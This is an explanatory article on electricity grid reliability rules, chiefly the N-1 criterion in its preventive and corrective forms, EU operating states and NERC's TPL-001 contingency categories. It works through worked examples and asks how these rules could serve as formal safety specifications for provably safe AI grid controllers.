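# Grid reliability rules as formal safety specifications: N-1, its variants and probabilistic criteria

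## How grids are kept secure, and what a formal safety specification is

An electricity transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and switches that carries power from generating stations to towns and factories. Equipment fails regularly, such as when lightning hits a line, a transformer overheats or a power station shuts down without warning. The companies that plan and run grids therefore follow a rule called N-1, where N is the number of pieces of equipment in service. If any one piece on a set list fails, the rest must keep working within their limits.

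Reliability rules like these have recently drawn interest from people who work on AI safety. Some argue that an AI system should control physical machinery only if a mathematical proof shows that it will keep the machinery safe, and they have named balancing electricity grids as a possible early use. Such a proof needs an exact definition of "safe". Power engineers have been writing reliability rules for decades, so their rulebooks are an obvious place to look for one.

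### Balance and flow

Grid wires store no energy, so generators and batteries must at every instant supply as much power as customers draw, plus what the lines lose as heat. When generation is short, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal value, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. When there is too much generation, it rises. In an example from FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2020), an introduction from the US federal energy regulator, a large generator fails in Kentucky and frequency dips from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of heavy spinning turbines briefly slows the fall, and speed controllers called governors then admit more steam, all before a human operator could act. If the frequency still drops much too low, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied, which engineers call load shedding.

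Getting the total right is not enough, because the power also has to travel over particular lines, and mostly nobody chooses which. A contract can name a seller and a buyer in different places, but it has no influence on the route. *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout, explains that power spreads over every available path in inverse proportion to the path's impedance, or opposition to alternating current.

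In a simple example, three identical lines join three substations, A, B and C, in a triangle. A power station at A sends 300 megawatts (MW) to a city at B. The direct line has half the impedance of the route through C, so it carries 200 MW and the route through C carries 100 MW. If lightning disconnects the direct line while the station keeps generating and the city keeps drawing power, all 300 MW flows through C, and the load on each of the two remaining lines rises almost instantly from 100 MW to 300 MW. If each line has a rating (the most it may carry) of 250 MW, both are now overloaded. If either then disconnects, the city loses power. Outages are called cascading when each one causes the next.

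With all three lines in service, the triangle could deliver 375 MW before the direct line reached its rating. It can deliver only 250 MW if it must survive the loss of any one line. The security requirement therefore reduces deliverable power by 125 MW, and customers pay more whenever that reduction keeps cheap power at A from reaching them.

### The exact model and the simplified one

Engineers compute flows on real networks with the AC power flow equations (AC for alternating current). For each substation $i$, the real power that enters the grid there is

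$$P_i = |V_i| \sum_j |V_j| \left(G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)\right)$$

Here $|V_i|$ is the size of the voltage, $\theta_i$ is its phase angle (how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the others), and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are constants that depend on the lines. A similar equation gives the reactive power, which does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields that AC equipment needs. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, and where there is too little of it the voltage drops, or in extreme cases collapses. *Time to AC-t* (Booth, Madadkhani and colleagues, 2026) describes the AC model as capturing all the steady-state physics of a network. This excludes the seconds of swinging that follow a fault. Within the steady state the model is practically exact, but its equations are nonlinear and take a lot of computation to optimise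 over.

The DC model is the usual shortcut. (The name comes from a resemblance to the equations for direct current, and the grid it describes is still an AC one.) It rests on three assumptions, which *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) lists: lines have no resistance, voltage sits at its nominal value everywhere, and angle differences are small enough that the sine of an angle equals the angle. What remains is a linear equation,

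$$P_i = \sum_j \frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

with $x_{ij}$ the reactance of the line, the part of its impedance that matters most at high voltage. The arithmetic for the triangle above used exactly this. Computers solve linear equations quickly even for very large networks, and according to *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for research on grid optimisation, the DC approximation underlies most electricity markets. Voltage and reactive power have disappeared from it altogether.

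How much accuracy the DC model loses depends on what it is used for. Booth and colleagues planned future grids for Germany and Texas with both models, and total costs agreed to within 1.2%. But the German plan from the DC model contained 8.1 gigawatts of batteries, against 16.6 in the AC plan, because only the AC model accounts for the reactive power that batteries also supply. They add that the size of this effect depends on how the equipment's reactive capability is modeled. Baker's *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) argues mathematically that the cheapest operating plan under the DC model never satisfies the AC equations, even after a correction for losses. The gap widens as the grid becomes more heavily loaded. In practice, many operators adjust the DC solution step by step until it fits the AC model. These differences matter little for a first estimate of line flows,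 but they matter more for a proof, because a theorem about the DC model does not automatically apply to the real grid.

### Security, adequacy and the N-1 rule

Reliability consists of adequacy, which means having enough generation to meet demand, and security, which means surviving sudden failures. The triangle can have a large surplus of power stations at A and still be insecure at 300 MW, and a grid that could survive any single failure can still run short of power in a cold week without wind. N-1 is a rule about security. Adequacy is measured separately, by the shortages expected over a year or a decade.

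The N-1 criterion requires the grid to stay within its limits after any one contingency on a specified list. A contingency is a single event that causes the sudden loss of one or more pieces of equipment. For example, one lightning strike can disconnect two circuits carried on the same towers. The limits cover heating, voltage and stability, where stability means that generators stay synchronized with one another and voltages do not rise or fall uncontrollably.

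North American texts often state the rule in terms of the worst case. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reasons that a grid ready for the worst single contingency is also ready for milder ones. This is sensible working advice, but the inference needs care because failures cannot always be ranked by severity. Losing one line may overload a transformer in the north, while losing another depresses the voltage in the south, and preparing for the first does not protect against the second. A machine would therefore have to check every contingency on the list.

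After a line fails, the rule applies again to the weakened grid, and operators have to make it secure against the next failure. FERC gives 30 minutes as the general maximum for this in North America. The criterion permits the grid to be unprotected against a second failure during that time.

Planners use N-1 to check whether the grid of five or ten years from now will cope under a range of assumed demands and power stations. If it won't, they can recommend a new line. Operators apply N-1 to the grid as it is now, and their remedies are to change what generators produce, switch equipment in or out, or, as a last resort, disconnect customers. In formal terms, the planner's claim covers many possible future grids, while the operator's covers one measured state and has to be checked again when that state changes. In the European Union, operators must repeat the check at least every 15 minutes.

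### Operating states

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) classifies the condition of a grid at any moment into one of five states. The table gives the main conditions for each state and illustrates them with the triangle, assuming that each line is rated at 250 MW and no corrective steps are available.

| State | Main condition | In the triangle |
|---|---|---|
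| Normal | Within limits now, and after any listed contingency | 240 MW to the city |
| Alert | Within limits now, but at least one listed contingency would break them | 300 MW |
| Emergency | At least one limit already broken | 390 MW: the direct line carries 260 |
| Blackout | More than half of the area's demand lost, or no voltage at all for three minutes | Both routes to the city out of service |
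| Restoration | The operator has begun its restoration plan | Power returning to the city |

A grid also enters the alert state if its reserves fall by more than 20% for over 30 minutes and nothing can make up the loss, or if its frequency deviates too far for too long. It also enters the emergency state if the operator's monitoring tools are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, even if every line is well within its limits.

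The state also depends on what the operator can do next. Suppose a power station beside the city can raise its output by 50 MW within 10 minutes, and the lines can carry 300 MW for 15 minutes. The triangle at 300 MW then moves from alert to normal, even though the power flows are unchanged, because the European Commission takes into account available remedial actions, the steps that bring a grid back within its limits. Security is called corrective if it relies on such steps after a failure and preventive if it doesn't. A program that classifies the state therefore needs data on how fast each power station responds and how long each line tolerates an overload.

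Much of this reads almost like computer code, but the article on the alert state cannot be translated literally. Its conditions follow the pattern "A and B, or C, or D", where A is that flows and voltages are within limits. By the usual convention of logic, "and" is applied before "or", so C or D would be sufficient without A, and a grid with an overloaded line could be in the alert and emergency states at once. The definitions earlier in the same regulation make clear that this is not intended, because they require a grid in the alert state to be within its limits. Control room operators are unlikely to misread the article, but a program would apply it wrongly unless somebody noticed the problem and chose the right reading.

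### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal to require safety proofs for AI systems, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines, in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable certificate proving that the system meets the specification within the world model.

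Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme that lists grid balancing among its possible demonstrations, explains why testing would not do instead. A test tries a finite number of cases, and a clean result gives little assurance about the cases nobody tried. He would prefer a guarantee over an infinite family $I$ of plausible starting conditions $C$, which one can write as

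$$\text{for every } C \in I: \quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p$$

with $p$ some small agreed number. Dalrymple also argues that the specification cannot come first. Harm happens in the world and not in the AI system's output, so a definition of harm needs a mathematical model of the world to refer to. Teams of people have to audit that model, because the certificate takes it as the truth.

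The components already seem to be available for a power grid. The power flow equations, together with data on lines and generators, could serve as the world model, and N-1 could serve as the specification. The AI system would set the output of power stations, and the verifier would prove that none of its settings leaves the grid exposed to a listed contingency.

Such a proof would cover only what the specification states. If the list for the triangle contains each line separately, a controller that sends 250 MW to the city is provably safe, but the proof does not cover a storm that takes down two lines at once. The proof would also hold only as far as the model is right. A proof in the DC model cannot rule out a voltage collapse at B, because the model does not include voltage. And if the 250 MW rating assumes a breeze, the line may sag into a tree at 240 MW on a hot, still afternoon, even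 though the proof is valid. None of these failures would be an error in the mathematics, because they would come from the list, the equations and the rating, which people chose before the proof began.

The official definitions of reliability leave the same choices open. NERC, which writes North America's grid standards, requires in its *Definition* of an adequate level of reliability that the grid avoid instability and cascading "when subject to predefined Disturbances". Its definition of operating reliability, reproduced in ps-wiki's *Operating Reliability* (2025), refers to "credible contingencies". Someone has to define those disturbances and decide which contingencies are credible. In Europe, each operator draws up its own contingency list and sets the limits for its own equipment, within principles set by regulation. The standards and the documents behind them may specify these choices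 precisely enough for a machine to apply them as written, in which case the grid already has its safety specification. Or the rules may have worked as well as they have because experienced engineers supplement them with judgment that nobody has written down.

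## Writing the N-1 rule as a formula

The N-1 criterion fits on one line. Let $C$ be the contingency list and $L$ the set of grid conditions in which every flow and voltage is within its limits. Let $F(s,u,c)$ be the condition the grid settles into if it starts in state $s$, follows operating plan $u$ and then suffers contingency $c$. The plan satisfies N-1 in that state if

$$\text{for every } c \in C: \quad F(s,u,c) \in L$$

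The state $s$ contains the conditions the operator can't currently change, such as customer demand, wind and lines out for maintenance. The plan $u$ contains what the operator can set, mainly the output of each power station. The world model $F$ consists of the power flow equations and their data.

The formula contains no probabilities. It requires the grid to survive every contingency on the list and leaves out all others. Stott, Alsac and Monticelli (1987), in *Security analysis and optimization*, called a power system secure if it has a low probability of blackout or equipment damage. N-1 replaces that aim with a test that engineers can run without knowing how likely any failure is.

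The European operating regulation defines the criterion in almost the same way. The *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* reproduces the definition, which requires the equipment still in service after a contingency to accommodate "the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". The definition doesn't specify whether security should be preventive or corrective, and the choice makes a large difference to costs.

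### The preventive form

In the older, preventive form, the operator does nothing after a failure. Alsac and Stott (1974), in *Optimal Load Flow with Steady-State Security*, started from an existing method for finding the best settings of a grid and added the outages as further constraints. Their method adjusted generator outputs, voltages and transformer settings so that nothing else exceeded its limits, either on the intact grid or after any listed outage. Engineers now call this kind of search security-constrained optimal power flow, or SCOPF. In the notation above, its preventive form is

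$$\min_u \ \text{cost}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(s,u) \in L \ \text{ and } \ F(s,u,c) \in L \ \text{ for every } c \in C$$

where $F(s,u)$ is the intact grid. The same $u$ appears in every constraint, so one plan has to be good enough for all the contingencies at once. A safety proof needs only the constraints. An AI controller could choose a needlessly expensive plan and still satisfy the specification.

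"Nothing" here means that nobody makes a new decision. Governors still admit more steam and some transformers still adjust automatically, so $F$ has to include those reactions. The boundary between preventive and corrective action is a matter of convention. The review *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (She, 2026) counts an automatic scheme that disconnects a generator as preventive if engineers fixed its logic beforehand, whereas NERC's terminology describes such schemes as taking corrective actions. For a formal specification, the label matters less than where the scheme appears in the formula. Fixed logic belongs in $F$, but a decision that somebody makes after the failure needs its own place.

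### The corrective form

Monticelli, Pereira and Granville (1987), in *Security-constrained optimal power flow with post-contingency corrective rescheduling*, gave it one. Their method first finds a cheap plan for the intact grid. It then checks, contingency by contingency, whether rescheduling the generators afterwards could remove every violation, and it tightens the plan where rescheduling would not be enough. The security constraint becomes

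$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is an } a \in R(u,c,T): \quad F(s,u,c,a) \in L$$

Here $a$ is a remedial action, and $R(u,c,T)$ is the set of actions that the rules permit, that remain possible under the plan after $c$, and that can finish within time $T$.

The rule is meant to be read as "for every contingency there is an action", which allows a different action for each failure. Somebody must therefore find out which contingency has happened before choosing the response. The reversed wording, "there is an action for every contingency", could mean that a single action must work for all of them, which is a much harder condition to meet.

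Capitanescu and Wehenkel (2008), in *A New Iterative Approach to the Corrective Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow Problem*, write the time limit as a bound on how far each control can move:

$$|u_c - u_0| \le T_c \cdot \frac{du_c}{dt}$$

where $u_0$ is the setting before the failure and $u_c$ the setting after correction. A power station that can raise its output by 2 MW a minute can therefore contribute at most 30 MW in 15 minutes. They also state the physical assumption behind the corrective form, which is that equipment can generally endure a violation for at least several minutes without damage.

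Monticelli and his co-authors reported the same security level as the usual method at lower operating cost. The security claim is more doubtful than the cost claim, which follows from logic alone. Doing nothing is always an available action, so every preventive plan also passes the corrective test, and the cheapest corrective plan cannot cost more than the cheapest preventive one.

European law nevertheless allows the corrective form, because the European Commission's definition of the normal state takes remedial actions into account. The definition of N-1 in the same regulation does not mention them.

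### A worked example with two lines

Two equal lines run from A to B. Each can carry 100 MW continuously, or 130 MW for 15 minutes. Customers at B use 180 MW. Power costs $20 per megawatt-hour from stations at A and $60 from stations at B. If A sends $x$ megawatts and the lines lose nothing, the hourly cost in dollars is

$$20x + 60(180 - x) = 10{,}800 - 40x$$

so every extra megawatt over the lines saves $40 an hour.

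Without N-1, A supplies all 180 MW. Each line carries 90 MW and the cost is $3,600 an hour. If either line fails, the other has to carry 180 MW, far above both of its ratings.

Under preventive N-1, the surviving line must be able to carry the whole transfer indefinitely, so $x$ cannot exceed 100. B's own stations produce the other 80 MW, and the security requirement raises the cost by $3,200 an hour, from $3,600 to $6,800.

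Under corrective N-1, the surviving line may carry up to 130 MW at first. Within 15 minutes, stations at B must raise their output, and stations at A must reduce theirs by the same amount, until the flow is down to 100 MW. If B can add $r$ megawatts in that time, the limit on the transfer is

$$x \le \min(130,\ 100 + r)$$

With $r = 30$, A can send 130 MW and the cost is $5,600. With $r = 20$, A can send only 120 MW and the cost is $6,000. Raising $r$ above 30 saves nothing more, because the 15-minute rating is then the tighter limit.

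The lower value of $r$ can result from a delay in giving the order, even if the power station is no slower. A station that gains 2 MW a minute adds 30 MW in 15 minutes, but only 20 MW if five minutes pass before anyone gives the order. Allowing for this delay costs $400 for every hour the plan is in use, whether or not a line fails.

### The minutes before the action takes effect

The corrective formula above tests only the grid's final state, so it does not produce the 130 MW limit in this example. Suppose B could add 80 MW in 15 minutes. The formula would then allow A to send all 180 MW, because the action would eventually reduce the flow to 100 MW. Until then, the surviving line would carry 50 MW more than its 15-minute rating, and it might well disconnect before the action finished.

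In *Improving the Statement of the Corrective Security-Constrained Optimal Power-Flow Problem*, Capitanescu and Wehenkel (2007) identified this gap and gave two examples on a 60-node test grid. In each, they computed the cheapest corrective plan against the loss of one major branch (a line or transformer), then simulated the loss without the correction.

In the first example, the grid was heavily loaded, and the plan relied on shifting 302 MW between generators after the failure. Without that shift, the AC power flow calculation diverged, and restoring a feasible state would have required disconnecting at least 49 MW of demand. This was interpreted as a high risk of voltage collapse, in which case the grid might never have reached the state that the formula tested. In the second example, the calculation found a solution, but several branches were loaded to between 124% and 158% of their limits.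 The planned action would have removed all these overloads, but a slight delay in taking it might have started a cascade.

Their remedy was to test the state just after the failure as well, against looser limits:

$$\text{for every } c \in C: \quad F(s,u,c) \in L_{\text{short}} \ \text{ and there is an } a \in R(u,c,T) \text{ with } F(s,u,c,a) \in L$$

With this addition, the best plan for the heavily loaded case was the same as the preventive plan. They concluded that operators should not rely on corrective action for a contingency that leaves the grid with no equilibrium. In the second case, cost fell almost linearly as they loosened the short-term limits. With no loosening, the corrective form cost as much as the preventive one. So the 1987 claim of equal security holds only if the grid survives until the corrective action takes effect, and the specification has to include this condition.

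The extra condition has since become common. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust N − k Security-constrained Optimal Power Flow Incorporating Preventive and Corrective Generation Dispatch*, impose both a short-term emergency limit and a long-term limit on each branch. The robust corrective models they compare theirs with had used only one. The choice of $F$ matters here too, because the DC model leaves out voltage and would have found a solution for the first example without giving any warning.

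Two tests still amount to two snapshots. As She points out, an acceptable end state does not establish a secure transition. The stricter alternative follows the grid continuously from the instant after the failure:

$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ and every } t \in [0, T_{\text{end}}]: \quad x_c(t) \in L(t)$$

where $x_c(t)$ is the condition of the grid $t$ minutes after contingency $c$. For the surviving line in the example, $L(t)$ would be 130 MW for the first 15 minutes and 100 MW after that. A full version would also limit how fast and how far frequency may fall, and the world model would need differential equations. This matters more as wind farms, solar farms and batteries replace spinning generators, because power electronics connect them to the grid and their behaviour in the first moments depends on control settings. Manufacturers sometimes keep those settings confidential, which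 makes an accurate $F$ hard to write.

### What the formula leaves open

A computer needs six inputs to evaluate N-1: the contingency list, the limits, the time allowed, the permitted actions, the model and the starting states. The table starts with the $5,600 plan, in which B's stations raise their output by 2 MW a minute, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | In the $5,600 plan | A different choice | Hourly cost then |
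|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency list, $C$ | Either line alone | Also both lines at once | $10,800 |
| Limits, $L$ | 130 MW for 15 minutes | 115 MW for 15 minutes | $6,200 |
| Time, $T$ | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | $6,000 |
| Permitted actions, $R$ | Changing generation | None | $6,800 |
| Model, $F$ | DC, no losses | AC | Higher, depending on losses and voltage |
| Starting states, $S$ | Demand of exactly 180 MW | Any demand up to 190 MW | $6,000 when demand is 180 MW |

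All of these plans satisfy N-1 under some set of inputs, and the most expensive costs almost twice as much as the cheapest. The largest increase comes from including the simultaneous failure of both lines in the contingency list. B then has to supply itself at all times, because no power station can respond quickly enough to replace the whole import.

The time allowed sometimes follows from the limits. NERC's *FAC-011-4*, its standard on methods for setting operating limits, lets flows on a grid without a contingency rise above normal ratings and use emergency ratings only if the operator could make the necessary adjustments within the emergency rating's duration. Researchers tend to choose a value themselves. *Security Constrained Unit Commitment with Corrective Transmission Switching* (2020), a model for scheduling power stations a day ahead, restricts generators to what they can do in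 10 minutes. Capitanescu and Wehenkel let each generator move by 2% of its range in their 2007 examples. In a test on another grid a year later, they allowed 8% after the loss of a line or transformer and 10% after the loss of a generator. These values are reasonable for an experiment, but N-1 does not imply any of them.

The permitted actions also need to be specified carefully. *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution of a Socio-Economic Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2024) includes load shedding among the actions after a contingency and adds its expected cost to the objective. If the two-line specification allowed load shedding, A could send 130 MW even with only 20 MW of fast generation at B, because the operator could cover the remaining 10 MW by disconnecting customers. The plan would meet the specification and cost $5,600 an hour, but some customers would lose power whenever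 a line failed. A specification that allows load shedding as an ordinary action therefore gives a weaker guarantee than most readers would expect from the term N-1.

Switching is another possible action. *An Accelerated-Decomposition Approach for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment with Corrective Network Reconfiguration* (2019) gives an example in which one line fails and overloads its neighbour. Opening the neighbour too sends the power through the rest of the network, which removes the overload at no extra cost. In the two-line example, opening the second line would cut B off from A. Operators can also do only a limited number of things in 15 minutes. Capitanescu, Martinez Ramos and colleagues, in *State-of-the-art, challenges, and future trends in security constrained optimal power flow*, list the use of a limited number of corrective actions among the issues in formulating the problem.

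The formula needs one more "for every" at the front, so that the plan has to work for each starting state $s$ in a set $S$. In the two-line example, suppose demand reaches 190 MW while B's stations stay at the planned 50 MW. The lines then together carry 140 MW, and the unchanged plan is no longer secure. Capitanescu and Wehenkel have also proposed a method that searches, a day ahead, for combinations of uncertain conditions and contingencies that even the best mix of preventive and corrective actions could not handle. Because the method relies on approximate solutions, it can find an insecure state but cannot prove that none exists.

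### What a proof of corrective security has to cover

A preventive proof is complete once every contingency passes the test in every starting state. The corrective form only requires that a suitable action exist, and that can be true even if the controller never takes it. To prove something about an AI controller, one has to replace "there is an action" with the controller's own decision rule. If $y$ stands for the measurements that reach the controller after the failure and $\pi(y)$ for the action it then chooses, the second part of the requirement becomes

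$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } c \in C: \quad \pi(y) \in R(u,c,T) \ \text{ and } \ F(s,u,c,\pi(y)) \in L$$

The first condition requires the action to be available and to finish on time, and the second requires it to be the correct one.

Whether a corrective action is available depends on the plan and on what has happened since the failure. B's stations can add 30 MW only if the plan has left them 30 MW of spare capacity. A battery that has just discharged to slow a fall in frequency has less energy left to relieve an overloaded line. Every part of the action also has to work. Karangelos and Wehenkel explain in *An iterative AC-SCOPF approach managing the contingency and corrective control failure uncertainties* (2019) that SCOPF chooses corrective actions without redundancy, so one failed step can leave a violation in place. If an action has ten steps and each succeeds independently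 99% of the time, the whole action succeeds about 90% of the time. The standard formulation assumes 100%, which several European operators consider a notable deficit in their existing tools, according to Karangelos and Wehenkel.

A corrective action must suit the state of the grid when it takes effect. Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2016), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, note that operators take corrective action under time pressure, and that the grid may change unpredictably between the choice of an action and its execution. A proof therefore needs assumptions about measurement errors and how much demand and wind can change in those minutes. It must also cover cases where the controller misidentifies the contingency, because the right response to one failure may make another worse.

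Before the rating expires, the controller has to detect the failure, choose an action and send the commands, and the power stations have to respond. According to *An Online Optimization Algorithm for Alleviating Contingencies in Transmission Networks* (2017), calculating the target state can take a substantial amount of time. The paper's alternative is to correct the grid in small steps and measure the result after each one, so that the physical network in effect solves the power flow equations. This avoids the slow calculation, but the proof then has to show that the steps bring the grid within safe limits before the rating expires.

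In the two-line example, the corrective plan saves $1,200 an hour over the preventive one. If a line fails and B's stations do not respond, the surviving line is still carrying 130 MW when its 15 minutes are up. If it then disconnects, B loses 130 of its 180 MW. Under the preventive plan, the surviving line carries 100 MW, which it can do indefinitely. Operators have increasingly accepted the risk of corrective plans because preventive measures are expensive, but the preventive plan is much easier to prove safe.

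Heavy loading, unexpected renewable output or a lack of effective controls can make N-1 impossible to satisfy (Capitanescu, 2019, *Approaches to Obtain Usable Solutions for Infeasible Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow Problems*). In the two-line example, this would happen if B's stations could produce at most 60 MW. After a failure, the remaining line could bring in only 100 MW, leaving customers 20 MW short. The operator could disconnect 20 MW of demand in advance, prepare to disconnect it if a line fails, or keep everyone supplied and accept the overload risk. The third option violates the N-1 formula, and the second satisfies it only if load shedding is a permitted action. The formula does not rank the plans that violate it, so a specification for an automatic controller needs a separate rule for what to do when N-1 cannot be satisfied.

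## Listing the failures to survive: the North American planning standard

The first input to the N-1 formula is the contingency list, $C$. North American planners take theirs from Table 1 of NERC's standard TPL-001-5.1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. The table sorts failures into eight categories, P0 to P7, and adds a separate list of "extreme events". P1 comes closest to what most people mean by N-1. Most of the later categories combine several failures and often have weaker requirements.

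Control-room operators draw up their own list under a separate standard on operating limits. The planners' annual assessment covers peak demand one or two years ahead, peak demand in year five, an off-peak period in one of the five years, and one later peak. Planners then repeat the near-term cases with a changed assumption, such as demand or which power stations run. They must also include some known maintenance outages. The set $S$ of starting states is therefore a few snapshots, and operators will face many combinations of demand, wind and lines out of service that no planner has studied.

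### The eight categories

A fault on the only line to a village cuts off the village, and TPL-001-5.1 allows that kind of loss after any failure. Load shedding, by contrast, disconnects customers whose own supply line still works. The standard's term for this is non-consequential load loss, and the last column of the table below shows where planners may rely on it.

Some of the entries concern equipment inside substations. A busbar is a conductor that joins several lines and transformers. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt fault current. A bus-tie breaker joins two busbars, so a fault inside it can disconnect both. Shunt devices, such as capacitor banks, help control voltage. A DC line often has two halves, called poles, which can fail separately.

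| Category | Starting state | What fails | May planners shed load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal | Nothing | No |
| P1 | Normal | One generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole | Only under footnote 12 |
| P2 | Normal | A line opens at one end without a fault | Only under footnote 12 |
| P2 | Normal | A fault on a busbar or inside a breaker | Not above 300 kV, except for bus-tie breakers |
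| P3 | One generator lost, then adjustments | Any item from P1 | Only under footnote 12 |
| P4 | Normal | A fault, and a breaker that sticks | Not above 300 kV, except for bus-tie breakers |
| P5 | Normal | A fault, and a protection component that has no backup | Not above 300 kV |
| P6 | One circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole lost, then adjustments | Another item of the same kinds | Yes |
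| P7 | Normal | Two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a DC line | Yes |

In every category the grid must remain stable, without cascading or an uncontrolled break-up into islands. Equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages within limits the planners choose. Planners may assume that operators change generation or switch lines after a failure, provided these steps take no longer than the ratings allow. The standard therefore allows the corrective form of N-1.

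Table 1 mostly lists faults, but the formula requires a list of the equipment that is out of service afterwards. Planners produce that list by simulating what the automatic protection would disconnect. In P4, for example, lightning strikes a line and the breaker that should isolate it sticks. Neighbouring breakers then have to open, which may also disconnect other lines on the same busbar. A program can calculate this only if it has the layout of each substation.

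P3 and P6 involve two failures with adjustments in between. For P6, the requirement is roughly

$$\text{for every } c_1 \text{ there is an } a \in R(u,c_1,T) \text{ such that for every } c_2: \quad F(s,u,c_1,a,c_2) \in L_{\text{shed}}$$

where $L_{\text{shed}}$ is the set of acceptable conditions when planners may shed load. Operators choose the adjustment $a$ before they know what will fail next, so one adjustment has to prepare the grid for every possible $c_2$. Table 1 mentions only "System adjustments" between the two losses. A program that picked a different adjustment for each pair of failures would in effect be assuming that operators could predict the second one.

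The table also has no category for the loss of a line followed by the loss of a generator, with adjustments in between. P3 covers a generator followed by a line, and P6 covers one line followed by another. A program that followed the table literally would skip the missing case. Most engineers would presumably treat it as P3, since the same two elements are out at the end, but operators make different adjustments after losing a line than after losing a generator.

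Grid planners have some choice about which failures to count as single. CAISO, California's main grid operator, treated the loss of a generator and then a circuit as a single contingency in its own planning standard, according to its comparison of old and new categories.

Planners may simulate only the events in Table 1 that they expect to have the more severe effects, and they keep a written rationale for their selection. Some selection is understandable, because a grid with 1,000 lines has nearly a million ordered pairs of lines for P6 alone. But a formal proof would have to cover the omitted pairs or show that they are milder than the selected ones.

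### The 300 kV threshold and the 75 MW cap

For most busbar faults, faulty breakers and failed protection, planners may rely on load shedding only if the equipment operates at 300 kilovolts (kV) or below. If an event removes equipment at several voltages, the lowest voltage applies, and an ordinary transformer counts at the voltage of its low side. For example, if a fault on a 345 kV busbar disconnects two 345 kV lines, planners may not shed load. If the busbar also feeds a transformer to the 138 kV network, the fault removes more equipment, yet planners may shed load because the lowest voltage is now 138 kV.

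Footnote 12 applies to P1, to P3 and to a line that opens at one end. It permits planned load shedding in "limited circumstances", up to 75 MW for US companies. In other countries, the responsible authorities decide the amount. FERC sent back an earlier version of the rule in 2012. FERC's order on the replacement, *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013), describes a mix of quantitative and qualitative conditions.

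The qualitative conditions are mostly about consultation. Before relying on the footnote in their near-term plans, planners must hold open meetings, answer written questions and provide a way to resolve disputes. They must estimate how many customers would lose power, how often and for how long, and explain the effect on the community's health, safety and welfare. They must also list the alternatives and say why they rejected them. In the first year of the assessment, if the planned shedding is 25 MW or more, or if the contingency is above 300 kV, planners must also make sure that the regulators of retail electricity do not object. NERC then decides whether the plan would harm the wider grid.

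In the two-line example, suppose again that B's stations can produce at most 60 MW, which leaves customers 20 MW short after one line fails. If the lines run at 300 kV or less, a US planner could accept this shortfall under footnote 12 after public consultation, without checking whether regulators object. A shortfall of 80 MW would exceed the footnote's 75 MW limit, and the planner would need another line, another power station or some other remedy. A program can check the shortfall against the limit, but it can't determine from a power flow calculation whether the consultation took place, so the specification would need a register of approved exceptions as an extra input.

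Footnote 12 does not apply to the more severe faults above 300 kV. As a result, planners may shed up to 75 MW after losing a single 345 kV line, but no load if a breaker also sticks and the fault removes several 345 kV lines. One would expect a rule based on likelihood to do the opposite, since a fault with a stuck breaker is much rarer. Even where load shedding is prohibited, planners may use it temporarily if circumstances beyond their control delay a remedy, as long as they document the problem and are working to resolve it.

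### Two lines, several categories

Suppose both lines from A to B fail. What the planner has to do about it depends on how they fail.

| How the two lines fail | Category | What the planner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Together, having shared towers for more than a mile | P7 | Meet the requirements, with load shedding if necessary |
| One fails, operators adjust the grid, then the other fails | P6 | Meet the requirements, with load shedding if necessary |
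| One fails, then the other before operators can adjust | Extreme event | Assess the impact |
| Together, on separate towers, as the only lines in their corridor | Extreme event | Assess the impact |

If the grid fails the test for P6 or P7, the planner must write a corrective action plan. The plan could include a new line, an automatic scheme that disconnects generators, or a new operating procedure. For an extreme event, the standard requires further work only if the study shows cascading. The planner must then conduct "an evaluation of possible actions" to make the event less likely or less harmful, but does not have to carry out any of them.

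The difference between P6 and P7 also affects the size of the shortage and how quickly load must be shed. In the $5,600 plan from the two-line example, A sends 130 MW and B's own stations produce 50 MW. If a tower collapses and both lines fail together (P7), B is immediately short by 130 MW. If the lines fail one at a time (P6), B's stations can add 30 MW within 15 minutes of the first failure, so the second leaves B short by 100 MW. Planners may cover either shortage by load shedding, but for P7 they would need an automatic scheme fast enough to keep B's stations running.

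Adding the loss of both lines to the contingency list raised the cost of that plan to $10,800 an hour, because customers at B had to keep their supply. Under P7 the same contingency need not raise the cost at all. A list of failures is therefore incomplete without the outcome that is acceptable for each one. If $C_k$ is the set of events in category $k$ and $L_k$ the set of acceptable outcomes, the formula becomes

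$$\text{for every category } k \text{ and every } c \in C_k: \quad F(s,u,c) \in L_k$$

with the two-stage version above for P3 and P6.

P7 exempts circuits that share towers for a mile or less. A falling tower there would still take down both lines, but the planner could treat their simultaneous loss as an extreme event. The footnote does not specify whether to add separate stretches together. If two circuits share towers for 0.7 miles at each end, a programmer implementing the rule would have to decide whether to compare 0.7 or 1.4 miles with the limit.

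The type of fault can also decide the category. An AC line has three phase conductors, and a fault that involves all three disturbs the grid much more than one that connects a single conductor to the ground. For P1, planners must show that the grid survives a three-phase fault on an AC line if the protection works properly. If a breaker sticks or a protection component fails, P4 and P5 cover only a single-phase fault, and the same failure with a three-phase fault is an extreme event.

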